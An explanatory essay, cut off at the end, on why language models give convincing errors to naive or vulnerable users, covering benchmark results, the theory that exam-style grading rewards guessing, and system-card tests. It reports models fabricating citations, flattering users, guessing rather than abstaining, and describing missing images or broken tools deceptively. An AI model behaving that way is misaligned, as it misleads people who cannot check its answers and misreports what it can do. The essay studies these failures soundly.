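# Why it is hard to make a language model that does not mislead naive or vulnerable users with convincing errors

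## What a convincing error is, and how common it is now

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of writing how words tend to follow one another, and uses this to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about symptoms, tax returns, tenancy agreements and personal problems. Many of the answers are correct, but some are false, and the false ones are usually worded as fluently and confidently as the true ones. People who asked because they didn't know the subject have little to help them spot these errors, though a reader who knows it may notice them.

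### Terms

A convincing error is a false or misleading answer that its reader has no evident reason to doubt. Whether an error is convincing therefore depends on who reads it. A parent with a feverish child may not notice a tenfold overdose in a chatbot's answer that a pharmacist would spot at once. An obvious mistake is one that the reader can see, such as a biography that gives a date of death earlier than the date of birth.

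A liar believes a statement is false and means to deceive. It is disputed whether a language model's inner workings allow it to do this, but the term "convincing error" applies either way. A parent who gives a child the wrong dose because of a model's answer does the same harm whether the model had the right figure and withheld it or never had it.

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model generates and presents as fact. The best-known kind is a fabricated source, such as a court case or journal article that does not exist but is cited with an author, date and page number. Fabricated sources make an answer look well supported, but they are among the easier errors to expose because anyone can search for the title without understanding the subject. A real source that does not support the claim is much harder to catch because someone has to read it. Some convincing errors are not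 hallucinations. For example, a chatbot may accurately copy an outdated rule from a genuine web page.

A convincing error can also consist entirely of true sentences. Suppose a patient in Glasgow asks what a prescription costs, and the chatbot correctly states the charge in England but doesn't mention that prescriptions are free in Scotland. The patient may then go without the medicine to save money.

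Developers build a chatbot in two stages. First they train a base model, which only predicts how a text is likely to continue. If it receives a question, it may answer it or may write more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, have people or other models rate its answers, and score it automatically on tasks where a program can check the result. Each round adjusts the model towards whatever scored well.

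Retrieval happens later, while the chatbot is in use. Software looks up documents or web pages and gives the model extracts along with the user's question, and the model bases its answer on them. This lets the chatbot use facts from after its training, but it can also cause new errors, since the software may fetch an outdated page or the model may misread a good one.

The people at risk fall into two overlapping groups. Naive users lack the knowledge of the subject, or of how models fail, that they would need to check an answer. Vulnerable users are more likely to believe a false answer, or to be badly harmed if they do, because of their age, health, distress, isolation or dependence. A healthy, solvent adult asking about an unfamiliar tax rule is naive without being vulnerable. A doctor in a mental-health crisis may be the reverse, able to check what a chatbot writes about a drug but in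 no state to judge a fluent argument that treatment would be pointless. Naivety depends on the subject, so the same doctor may be naive about tax, and vulnerability can come and go within a week.

### A simple model of the risk

A rough product ties these ideas together:

expected harm = chance of error × chance that the user accepts it × cost if accepted

The middle factor measures overreliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. To see how much it matters, suppose that 50 of every 1,000 answers are false, and that an expert accepts 20% of the false ones and a novice 80%.

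| Invented figures, per 1,000 answers | False answers | Accepted by the expert | Accepted by the novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| After the developer halves the errors | 25 | 5 | 20 |

Halving the errors halves the number of false answers each user believes, but the novice still believes 20, twice as many as the expert did before the improvement. To bring the novice down to the expert's original 10, the developer would have to cut the false answers from 50 to about 12.

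Different remedies act on different factors. Abstention, where a model declines to answer because it is unsure rather than because a rule forbids the answer, reduces the number of false answers that reach users. A statement of confidence affects whether users accept an answer, provided that they read it as intended and the model is well calibrated, so that answers given at 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. Disclosure, which means telling users about a system's limits, its sources or which model is answering, also affects acceptance, if it has any effect. Developers know least about how much harm an accepted error does, since that depends on the savings, health and deadlines of people they have never met.

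The product is a simplification, and it is optimistic in at least two ways. It treats the factors as separate when they probably move together. If fewer errors made the novice more trusting, so that acceptance rose from 80% to 96%, then halving the errors would leave 24 false beliefs instead of 20. Using the average harm also hides the rare disaster among many trivial errors. The formula also ignores true answers that a user rejects, so a warning that frightened people out of good medical information would look like a success.

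### What recent tests have found

No single figure gives the first factor, the chance of error. If an answer makes five claims and one is wrong, the error rate is 20% when counted by claim and 100% when counted by answer. Some benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience, calculate a hallucination rate only over the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. The choice of questions matters at least as much. The tests that follow all used questions that researchers wrote or selected, often because they were hard, rather than a random sample of what ordinary people ask. They also measured errors but not whether a given reader would have believed them.

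The clearest improvement is in invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. When Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the exercise with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, invented citations had become rare, though some other models still produce them. Turner (2026), in a commentary on that paper, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets its results as showing that the leading models' rate of invented citations is at or close to zero.

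That comparison was one of 50 by Queen and Zou, who repeated the experiments behind widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date, then divided the line's value at 30 September 2026 by the effect size in the original paper. They called a finding expired if the result was a fifth or less. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

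Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Models used to abandon correct answers when a user challenged them, but that finding no longer holds, and neither do five others among the eleven on sycophancy and deception. Three effects grew stronger, including models' tendency to praise a piece of work more once the user has said they like it. Post-training on human approval is a likely source of this habit. Someone who pushes back on a correct answer about a drug interaction is therefore safer than they were in 2023, but someone who shows a chatbot a business plan they already love may be worse off.

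In the re-test, an effect can expire on the fitted trend but remain strong in particular models, including one that a given user has. The re-test may also overstate how quickly failures in general disappear, because developers have had the most reason to fix widely cited ones. Most of the 50 findings had failed or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication, so any error rate reported in this field is nearly useless without a model name and a date.

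#### Real sources, wrong contents

A chatbot that no longer invents sources can still cite real ones that do not say what it claims. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests for these two errors separately. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model, playing the user, asked two follow-ups to each, so every conversation had three turns. The instructions required the model under test to cite a source for each factual claim. In the three subjects other than programming, an automatic judge split the answers into single claims, fetched the full text of the cited sources where it could, and checked whether each source existed as described and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

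In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge, and cited the correct paper. But according to that paper, the question set requires answers that do not change over time.

Web search helped a good deal. Averaged over the four subjects, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5, the best performer, fell from 60.0% to 30.2% when it could search, and for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. On the questions about research papers the two checks came apart:

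| Research questions | Source missing or misdescribed | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly cured the fault that a novice could have found and left much of the one a novice could not. Fan and colleagues suggest a reason. The title of a paper turns up all over the web, while its detailed contents appear only in the full text, often in a PDF file that the models could not open from a search result. Errors also carried over within a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer came back in later ones, and in the subjects that required citations the error rate rose as the conversation went on. (In programming it fell, apparently because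 the follow-up questions were narrower.)

In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models often abstained when asked about made-up artworks and papers, but were more inclined to guess about real, obscure ones. The proposed explanation is that the training text contains enough about an obscure item for a model to attempt an answer, but too little for it to get the answer right. If that is correct, a question about a small local scheme or a rare condition is riskier than one about something that does not exist.

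These percentages need discounting before anyone applies them to everyday use. Fan and colleagues designed their test to be hard, and half of its research questions concern papers with between 5 and 30 citations. A claim may also be true even if its cited source does not support it. In a check on roughly 120 claims, the judge matched human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, which is respectable given that the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The test dates from February 2026, and newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in it. Queen and Zou class hallucination in niche subjects as an effect that has weakened but not expired, which is some reason to expect lower rates now.

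#### Old rules, wrong rules and missing rules

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes a test of chatbots on questions closer to ordinary life than a request for a literature review. Full Fact's staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Some were simple and factual, and others were on contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Human reviewers marked the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

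The results were better than the title suggests. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. The recurring faults were subtler, such as presenting outdated information as current or missing a change in a policy or figure. Several chatbots gave a rule that applies in one of the United Kingdom's four nations as though it applied in all four. A few answers were inconsistent, and in one case a model abandoned a coherent answer.

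Outdated rules and rules that apply somewhere else are nearly perfect examples of convincing errors. The rule exists, or once did, and a search will probably turn up a page that confirms it. A user in Cardiff would have to know already that Wales might have different rules to doubt the answer, and a user who knew that would have mentioned Wales in the question. Twenty-two questions about one country can't establish a general error rate, but repeating them daily provides evidence that a chatbot that answers well one day may not do so the next.

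Chatbots did worse on claims that were still spreading. In a separate analysis published in August, Full Fact (2026) asked them about fake images and false stories then circulating online. Several models returned misinformation, both before and after the charity had written about the claims. Retrieval works poorly for new rumours because the web may hold many copies of the rumour and few corrections.

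*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that the British firm Saturn put 121 consumer finance questions to 18 models, five times each, and assessed more than 10,000 responses. The questions covered debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. Across the 17 models still in service, 57% of answers failed. On hard questions, where several tax rules interact and the answer needs exact figures, 88% failed.

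The marking explains much of this, because an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Randall reports that 37.1% of the failures were incomplete in a general way, and another 18.4% left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Fabricated rules made up 6.1% of failures and outdated guidance 2.3%. If each failed answer has one label, then about 3.5% of all answers invented a rule (6.1% of 57%), while nearly a third left something out. Saturn's results can therefore be fairly described as either "wrong most of the time" or "invents a rule about one time in thirty".

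How much a failure matters to a saver depends on what the answer left out. An answer that explains a tax relief correctly but omits the deadline for claiming it can cost as much as one that invents a rule, and the error is even harder to notice. Omitting a standard warning may cost nothing. Randall gives no figure for how human advisers would do under the same marking. Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers, so it has a commercial interest in consumers distrusting general chatbots, which is a reason to want somebody else to repeat the test. But that interest does not explain away the difference Saturn found between free models, which failed 63% of the time, and paid ones, which failed 49% of the time. People who cannot afford an adviser are more likely to use the free version, and losing a few hundred pounds hurts them more, so the first and third factors in the risk model are both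 higher for them.

#### Right once, and right every time

Most published scores measure how often a model is right on one attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often leading models are right every time on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one question and three close variants that change, for example, the names or the layout.

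They ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models and calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be correct. This measure is severe. A model that gets five of the six right has a single-try accuracy of 83% but scores only one third, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. Multiplying the scores of the four prompts in the family gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

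The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and averaged 85.8% on the family measure. The gap between the two scores widens quickly for lower-ranked models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single tries and 63.0% on the family measure, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, scored 68.7% and 18.6%.

Some of this is because small risks add up. But a model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular prompts. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half from prompts where the answer varied. Users are often advised to ask the chatbot again. This can expose an answer that varies, but if the model makes the same mistake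 every time, the second answer will agree with the first and make the user more confident in it.

The exam does not measure how often models make errors overall, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development. Failures of visual perception also made up 73% of the wrong answers. Many of these mistakes would be obvious to anyone looking at the same picture, but a blind person who relies on a chatbot to describe a photograph cannot check, for example, how many mugs are in it.

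Kelly and colleagues also recorded whether the wrong answers sounded doubtful, which few error counts do. They had Claude Fable 5.2 read one failed response for each prompt that a model got wrong. It found some expression of doubt, or an alternative answer, in 39% of the failures by Anthropic's models, 14% by Google's and 7% by OpenAI's. A second judge, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, gave lower figures in the same order (26%, 10% and 6%). By either count, most of the wrong answers expressed no doubt, which fits Saturn's finding that chatbots gave wrong financial answers in the same authoritative tone as right ones. It is unknown whether the doubt would have helped a reader, because nobody labelled the correct answers for doubt, and a model may hedge just as often when it is right.

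## How text training and exam-style grading produce confident guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident-sounding errors to two ordinary steps in building a chatbot. Text training produces a base model that generates some falsehoods even if every document it learned from was true. Tests that mark answers only as right or wrong then reward the finished assistant for guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026.

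"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each reply looked certain, and only the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing.

When a language model is uncertain, it spreads probability over many possible answers. The software draws one of them, worded in the style of the text the model learned from. Biographies and obituaries give dates of birth without hedging, so a user who asks once for a person's date of birth sees a single date, stated the same way.

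### Text generation as a true-or-false quiz

The theorem concerns models that have learned well how language in general is distributed, which is the purpose of text training. This excludes programs that make no errors because they always produce "I don't know" or recite their training documents word for word.

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with the easier task of labeling plausible statements as valid or as errors. They call this task the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random, each with an equal chance of being picked.

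A language model can take this quiz without further training, because it assigns a probability to every text. The cut-off is one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. A statement with a higher probability than that gets the label "valid", and any other statement gets the label "error". The theorem links the model's quiz results to the falsehoods it generates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

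- err is the model's error rate, meaning the probability that a text it generates is false.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz statements that it labels wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| the number of plausible falsehoods. Their ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the cut-off and how often those same texts occur in the language it is learning.

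The proof deals separately with texts above and below the cut-off. Above it, the model's quiz mistakes are falsehoods that it labels as valid. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. Each one therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate when generating text as to its error rate on the quiz.

Below the cut-off, the mistakes are true texts to which the model gives too little probability. These texts make up a certain share of real language, and if δ is small, about the same share of the model's output must also fall below the cut-off. There are only |V| true texts, and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they can account for very little of that output, and the rest is false.

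As an example of the bound, suppose that a woman's date of birth appears nowhere in the training data and that the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date as an error. It is wrong only on the true half of the quiz, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

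#### Why δ is small after text training

The theorem holds for any model, but it guarantees errors only when δ is small. A model that always answered "I don't know" would put all its probability on a response that is rare in real text, so its δ would be close to 1 and the bound would allow an error rate of zero.

Ordinary text training reduces δ. It minimises cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to text that really occurs. Suppose texts above the cut-off make up 30% of real language but 40% of what the model generates. Scaling their probabilities down a little, and the rest up to compensate, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss changes at a rate of exactly δ under this adjustment. If training has reached a point where no small adjustment lowers the loss, and the model is flexible enough to make this one, δ must be near zero.

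This condition is much weaker than calibration in the usual sense, since it only compares two totals at one cut-off. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would meet it perfectly despite having learned nothing. The theorem therefore assumes little about the base model, so its bound is hard to avoid by improving the training. Reinforcement learning in post-training can undo the calibration, so the bound may have little relevance to a finished assistant.

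### Facts that appear only once

Even a perfect learner has to guess at a fact that follows no pattern if it has never seen that fact. A model can learn the patterns of grammar and spelling from other examples, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how many such facts a model is missing. This rate is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples.

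The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a large random sample belong to people who appear in it only once, then about a fifth of the next birthdays drawn from the same source will belong to people who are not in the sample. The theorem would hold even for a model that retained every date in its training data, and that model's errors would all concern people missing from the data. The result therefore does not mean that models lose whatever appeared only once in training.

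For facts of this kind, the theorem gives a bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The 2 is there because each question has two acceptable answers, the true one and "I don't know".

Suppose 20 million of 100 million training examples are each the only mention of somebody's birthday, which gives a singleton rate of 0.20, and each person has 364 possible wrong dates. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.42, so the third term is 145.5/10,000, or about 0.0146. The error rate is therefore at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, which is about 0.180 − δ.

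The theorem also shows that a simple method, which memorises every date it has seen and otherwise picks one at random, is perfectly calibrated and has an error rate of at most about 0.201 with the same figures. The singleton rate therefore nearly determines the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. With only a million examples, the floor on the error rate would drop to about 0.077, because the third term grows as the data shrinks.

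Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because the theorem already covers text that includes such answers. A person who writes that they don't know a neighbour's birthday is describing their own knowledge. A model that imitates such sentences learns how often people admit ignorance about a subject, which is different from learning which questions it can't answer correctly itself.

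The singleton bound implies that a model is most likely to have missed facts that few documents mention. Naive users will also struggle to check these facts, because there are few documents to check them against. For example, a model is more likely to be wrong about the terms of a village charity's hardship fund than about the capital of France, and the error is harder for a user to catch. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models guessed more readily about obscure real works than about invented ones.

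The singleton rate explains invented references less well. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* version, a published article usually appears in several places, such as its author's web page and other articles' reference lists. Titles should therefore have a low singleton rate, yet models were notorious for inventing them. The researchers suggest that the fault lay in how neural networks store such facts, since a plain database built from the same text would have been more reliable.

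#### A test with controlled data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier form of the bound, which Kalai and Vempala had proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements that each listed a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They changed how often facts were repeated to vary the share that appeared only once.

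As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The slope is gentler than you would expect from the singleton rate alone, but the bound also subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The exact relationship varied so much between kinds of model that Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect, not a formula for its size.

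They then deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about the facts in those examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40% while accuracy held steady, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tried. This supports the theory's implication that a base model can become more truthful by becoming less well calibrated. They also fine-tuned larger language models on short biographies, but nobody has run the same experiment on the full training text of a leading model. Kalai and Vempala were the journal's reviewers for the paper, so a replication by people with no stake in the theorem would be useful.

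### Other errors in a base model

The theorem applies whatever the reason a model fails the Is-It-Valid quiz. Missing facts are one reason, and another is that some models represent a task badly. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials, and some answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta AI were as high as six or seven.

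The cause is probably that language models process text in chunks called tokens. DeepSeek's models receive the word as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Training on more text would have been an inefficient way to fix the problem.

A model may also make errors when a question differs too much from its training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may get wrong because text with that exact wording is rare. Other tasks are too hard for any computer in the time available. A model cannot decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, but it can easily produce a sentence that looks like the decryption.

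The theory assumes error-free training text, but real collections contain many falsehoods, and a base model may reproduce them. Unlike a one-off fact, a popular myth appears thousands of times, so a model may learn it as thoroughly as it learns the name of a capital city. Post-training has reduced errors of this kind, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It can draw on written corrections, which usually exist for popular myths but rarely for errors about obscure facts, such as a little-known person's birthday.

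### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain wherever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking tests works against this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake, and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, if a model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly, guessing is worth 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining is worth nothing.

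Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses and gets a quarter of them right, so it scores 70 but gives 30 false answers. A ranking by accuracy places the guessing model higher.

Two of OpenAI's small models show the same pattern in practice. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

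| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

The older model, o4-mini, scored 4.6 percentage points higher on accuracy but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make their best guess on every question. GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's earlier, lower score had come from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge. Its error rate also rose to 76.7%. Nearly all of the original difference in wrong answers came from whether the models guessed or abstained when they lacked the answer.

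Accuracy scores can also discourage developers from adopting a remedy that works. In another experiment on the same questions, each of four leading models answered twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
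| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

(The percentages of wrong answers follow from the published accuracy figures and a second published score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.)

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it would have lowered every model's place in a ranking by accuracy. GPT-5 is safer with the check for someone who can't verify its answers, because about a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with nearly half without the check. However, it also leaves many more questions unanswered, including some it would have got right.

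Web search may supply the right answer, which makes guessing less necessary. But when the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong marking still favours guessing over abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can abstain when guessing would lower its expected score.

### Ten benchmarks and their marking schemes

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks from four leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong marking is. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine several benchmarks into one ranking. The other two each cover a single benchmark, SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions).

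| Benchmark | What it tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | None |
| BBH | Mixed hard tasks | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | None |
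| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | None |
| WildBench | Conversations with real users | Some |

WildBench, the one exception, may still favour guessing. A second language model marks each answer out of ten. An answer that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer with some problems, which may include hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing an invented fact.

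Several of these benchmarks use language models as markers, which sometimes accept a long wrong answer as correct, and this slightly increases the reward for bluffing. However, the ten benchmarks are a small sample chosen for their prominence. The full HELM collection has hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" is the right answer. Rewarding bluffing also matters less on some tests, such as those that grade software patches, because a failed patch is unlikely to mislead someone looking for medical advice.

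The *Nature* version of April 2026 repeats the survey with leaderboards last accessed in June 2025, so it doesn't show whether any of the ten has changed its marking since. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. One sign of change elsewhere is a "net score" that Kalai and colleagues mention, from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) The net score deducts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

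The AA-Omniscience benchmark publishes a hallucination rate alongside accuracy. According to the blog Live in the Future, the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The blog is a weak source, and it gives all three models an accuracy of about 57%, which looks like a copying error. If the hallucination rates are right, GPT-5.5 guessed on most of the questions it could not answer, even though OpenAI researchers had already explained why models guess.

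### Answers about images that were not there

A model can also guess when the question is missing something. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test based on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. The testers removed the images but left the questions, so the only honest response was to point out that there was no chart. They classed 87% of responses from o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

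If a user's photo of a rash or a bank statement fails to upload, the model may therefore still describe it in detail. The user knows they chose a picture to send, and nothing in the reply suggests that the model never received it.

OpenAI attributes the improvement to a change in rewards. During post-training, it gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some tasks referred to missing information, such as an image. In others, the web browser did not work or a programming job had an obstacle that the model could not remove.

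| Test (lower is better) | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Image missing | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tool broken | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible programming task | 47% | 17% |

These results support the claim that rewards shape guessing, though they come from comparing two different models, not from a controlled experiment. They are also weak evidence of how a model would behave in unfamiliar situations, because the tests closely resemble the training tasks. OpenAI also used AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that are unanswerable or leave out something essential. When abstaining was the right response, the abstention rate rose only from 44% to 53%. Learning to notice a missing chart seems to have helped much less with noticing a flawed question.

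The improvement did not fully last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that the new model was more likely than its predecessors to make up answers about missing images. Part of the cause was strict instructions about the form of the answer, such as to output only an integer. A model that obeys such an instruction cannot say that the image is missing, so it guesses, and the user cannot tell that the answer is a guess. Companies that build products on language models often impose fixed formats like this.

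Deception was much rarer in ordinary use. Before release, OpenAI's automated monitors found it in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's responses to real users, slightly less than for GPT-5. This includes fabricated facts and citations, and answers more confident than the model's own reasoning justified. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the new model rewrote the last reply in conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. OpenAI concluded that a very large rise in deceptive behaviour was unlikely. The check could have caught a sharp deterioration, but it does not measure how often the model is deceptive when an image is missing.

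### How much the marking explains

The argument about marking shows which strategy earns the highest score, but not how strongly marking affects the behaviour of real models. Developers choose training data, methods and final versions partly by benchmark scores, and many automatic rewards in post-training also depend only on whether an answer is right. But a developer can accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini, which scored below its predecessor on SimpleQA.

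*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive argument. It argues that a language model only computes the next token and has no mechanism for withholding an answer, so it makes no sense to say the model chose to guess when it could have abstained. The paper concludes that the fault lies in the architecture and that changing the rewards cannot fix it.

This objection goes too far, because "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens that a model can learn to produce. GPT-5-mini gave that or another non-answer on 63% of the SimpleQA questions. A weaker version of the objection is harder to dismiss. To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some internal signal that separates what it has learned from what merely sounds right, and a marking scheme can't create that signal from nothing. The GPT-5-mini result suggests that a useful signal exists for short factual questions, since the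 model avoided far more wrong answers than right ones.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study, makes the narrower criticism that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for answering anyway, but do not separate them by experiment. The study tries to separate them by comparing questions that have no answer with questions about obscure but real items. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest response to each is different. If the model also behaves differently on the two kinds, inability alone cannot explain its behaviour.

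The remedy depends on the cause of the error. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose because it never learned the right one, better training data or a reliable reference work may fix the answer. If it was rewarded for answering even when it didn't know, the developer has to change the reward, since more data will only move the guesses to rarer questions.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are avoidable, although their research is often summarized as showing that language models will always hallucinate. Their bound makes errors unavoidable only for calibrated base models. Anyone could build a model that never hallucinates by having it answer a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for arithmetic, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. In the *Nature* version, they add that a finished assistant should be poorly calibrated in the theorem's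 sense, since it should not reproduce the base model's guesses. In a talk that shares the original paper's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. They define hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and a function that gives the true answer. If "I don't know" counts as a mismatch, this result does not contradict the one above, because a model that cannot answer every question correctly can still avoid giving false answers if it is allowed to abstain.

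The theory's definition of "error" has also changed. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinated whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. That framework also had no prompts. The 2025 version defines errors as a separate set of false texts and adds prompts and abstention, which brings it closer to a person asking a chatbot a question. It still treats all errors as equally bad, so giving a birthday that is one day off counts the same as recommending a fatal dose.

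### The trade-off between validity and breadth

The question-and-answer machine avoids errors by covering very little. Researchers who study language generation ask whether every reliable system must also give up coverage.

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan set the problem up as a game. An opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning any set of strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates, then reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must produce a new string from the same language, and it gets no feedback on whether it succeeded. The algorithm wins if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes.

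They proved that an algorithm can always win, even where it could never identify the language the opponent had picked. It wins by restricting itself, as more strings arrive, to narrower and narrower sets that are certain to be safe.

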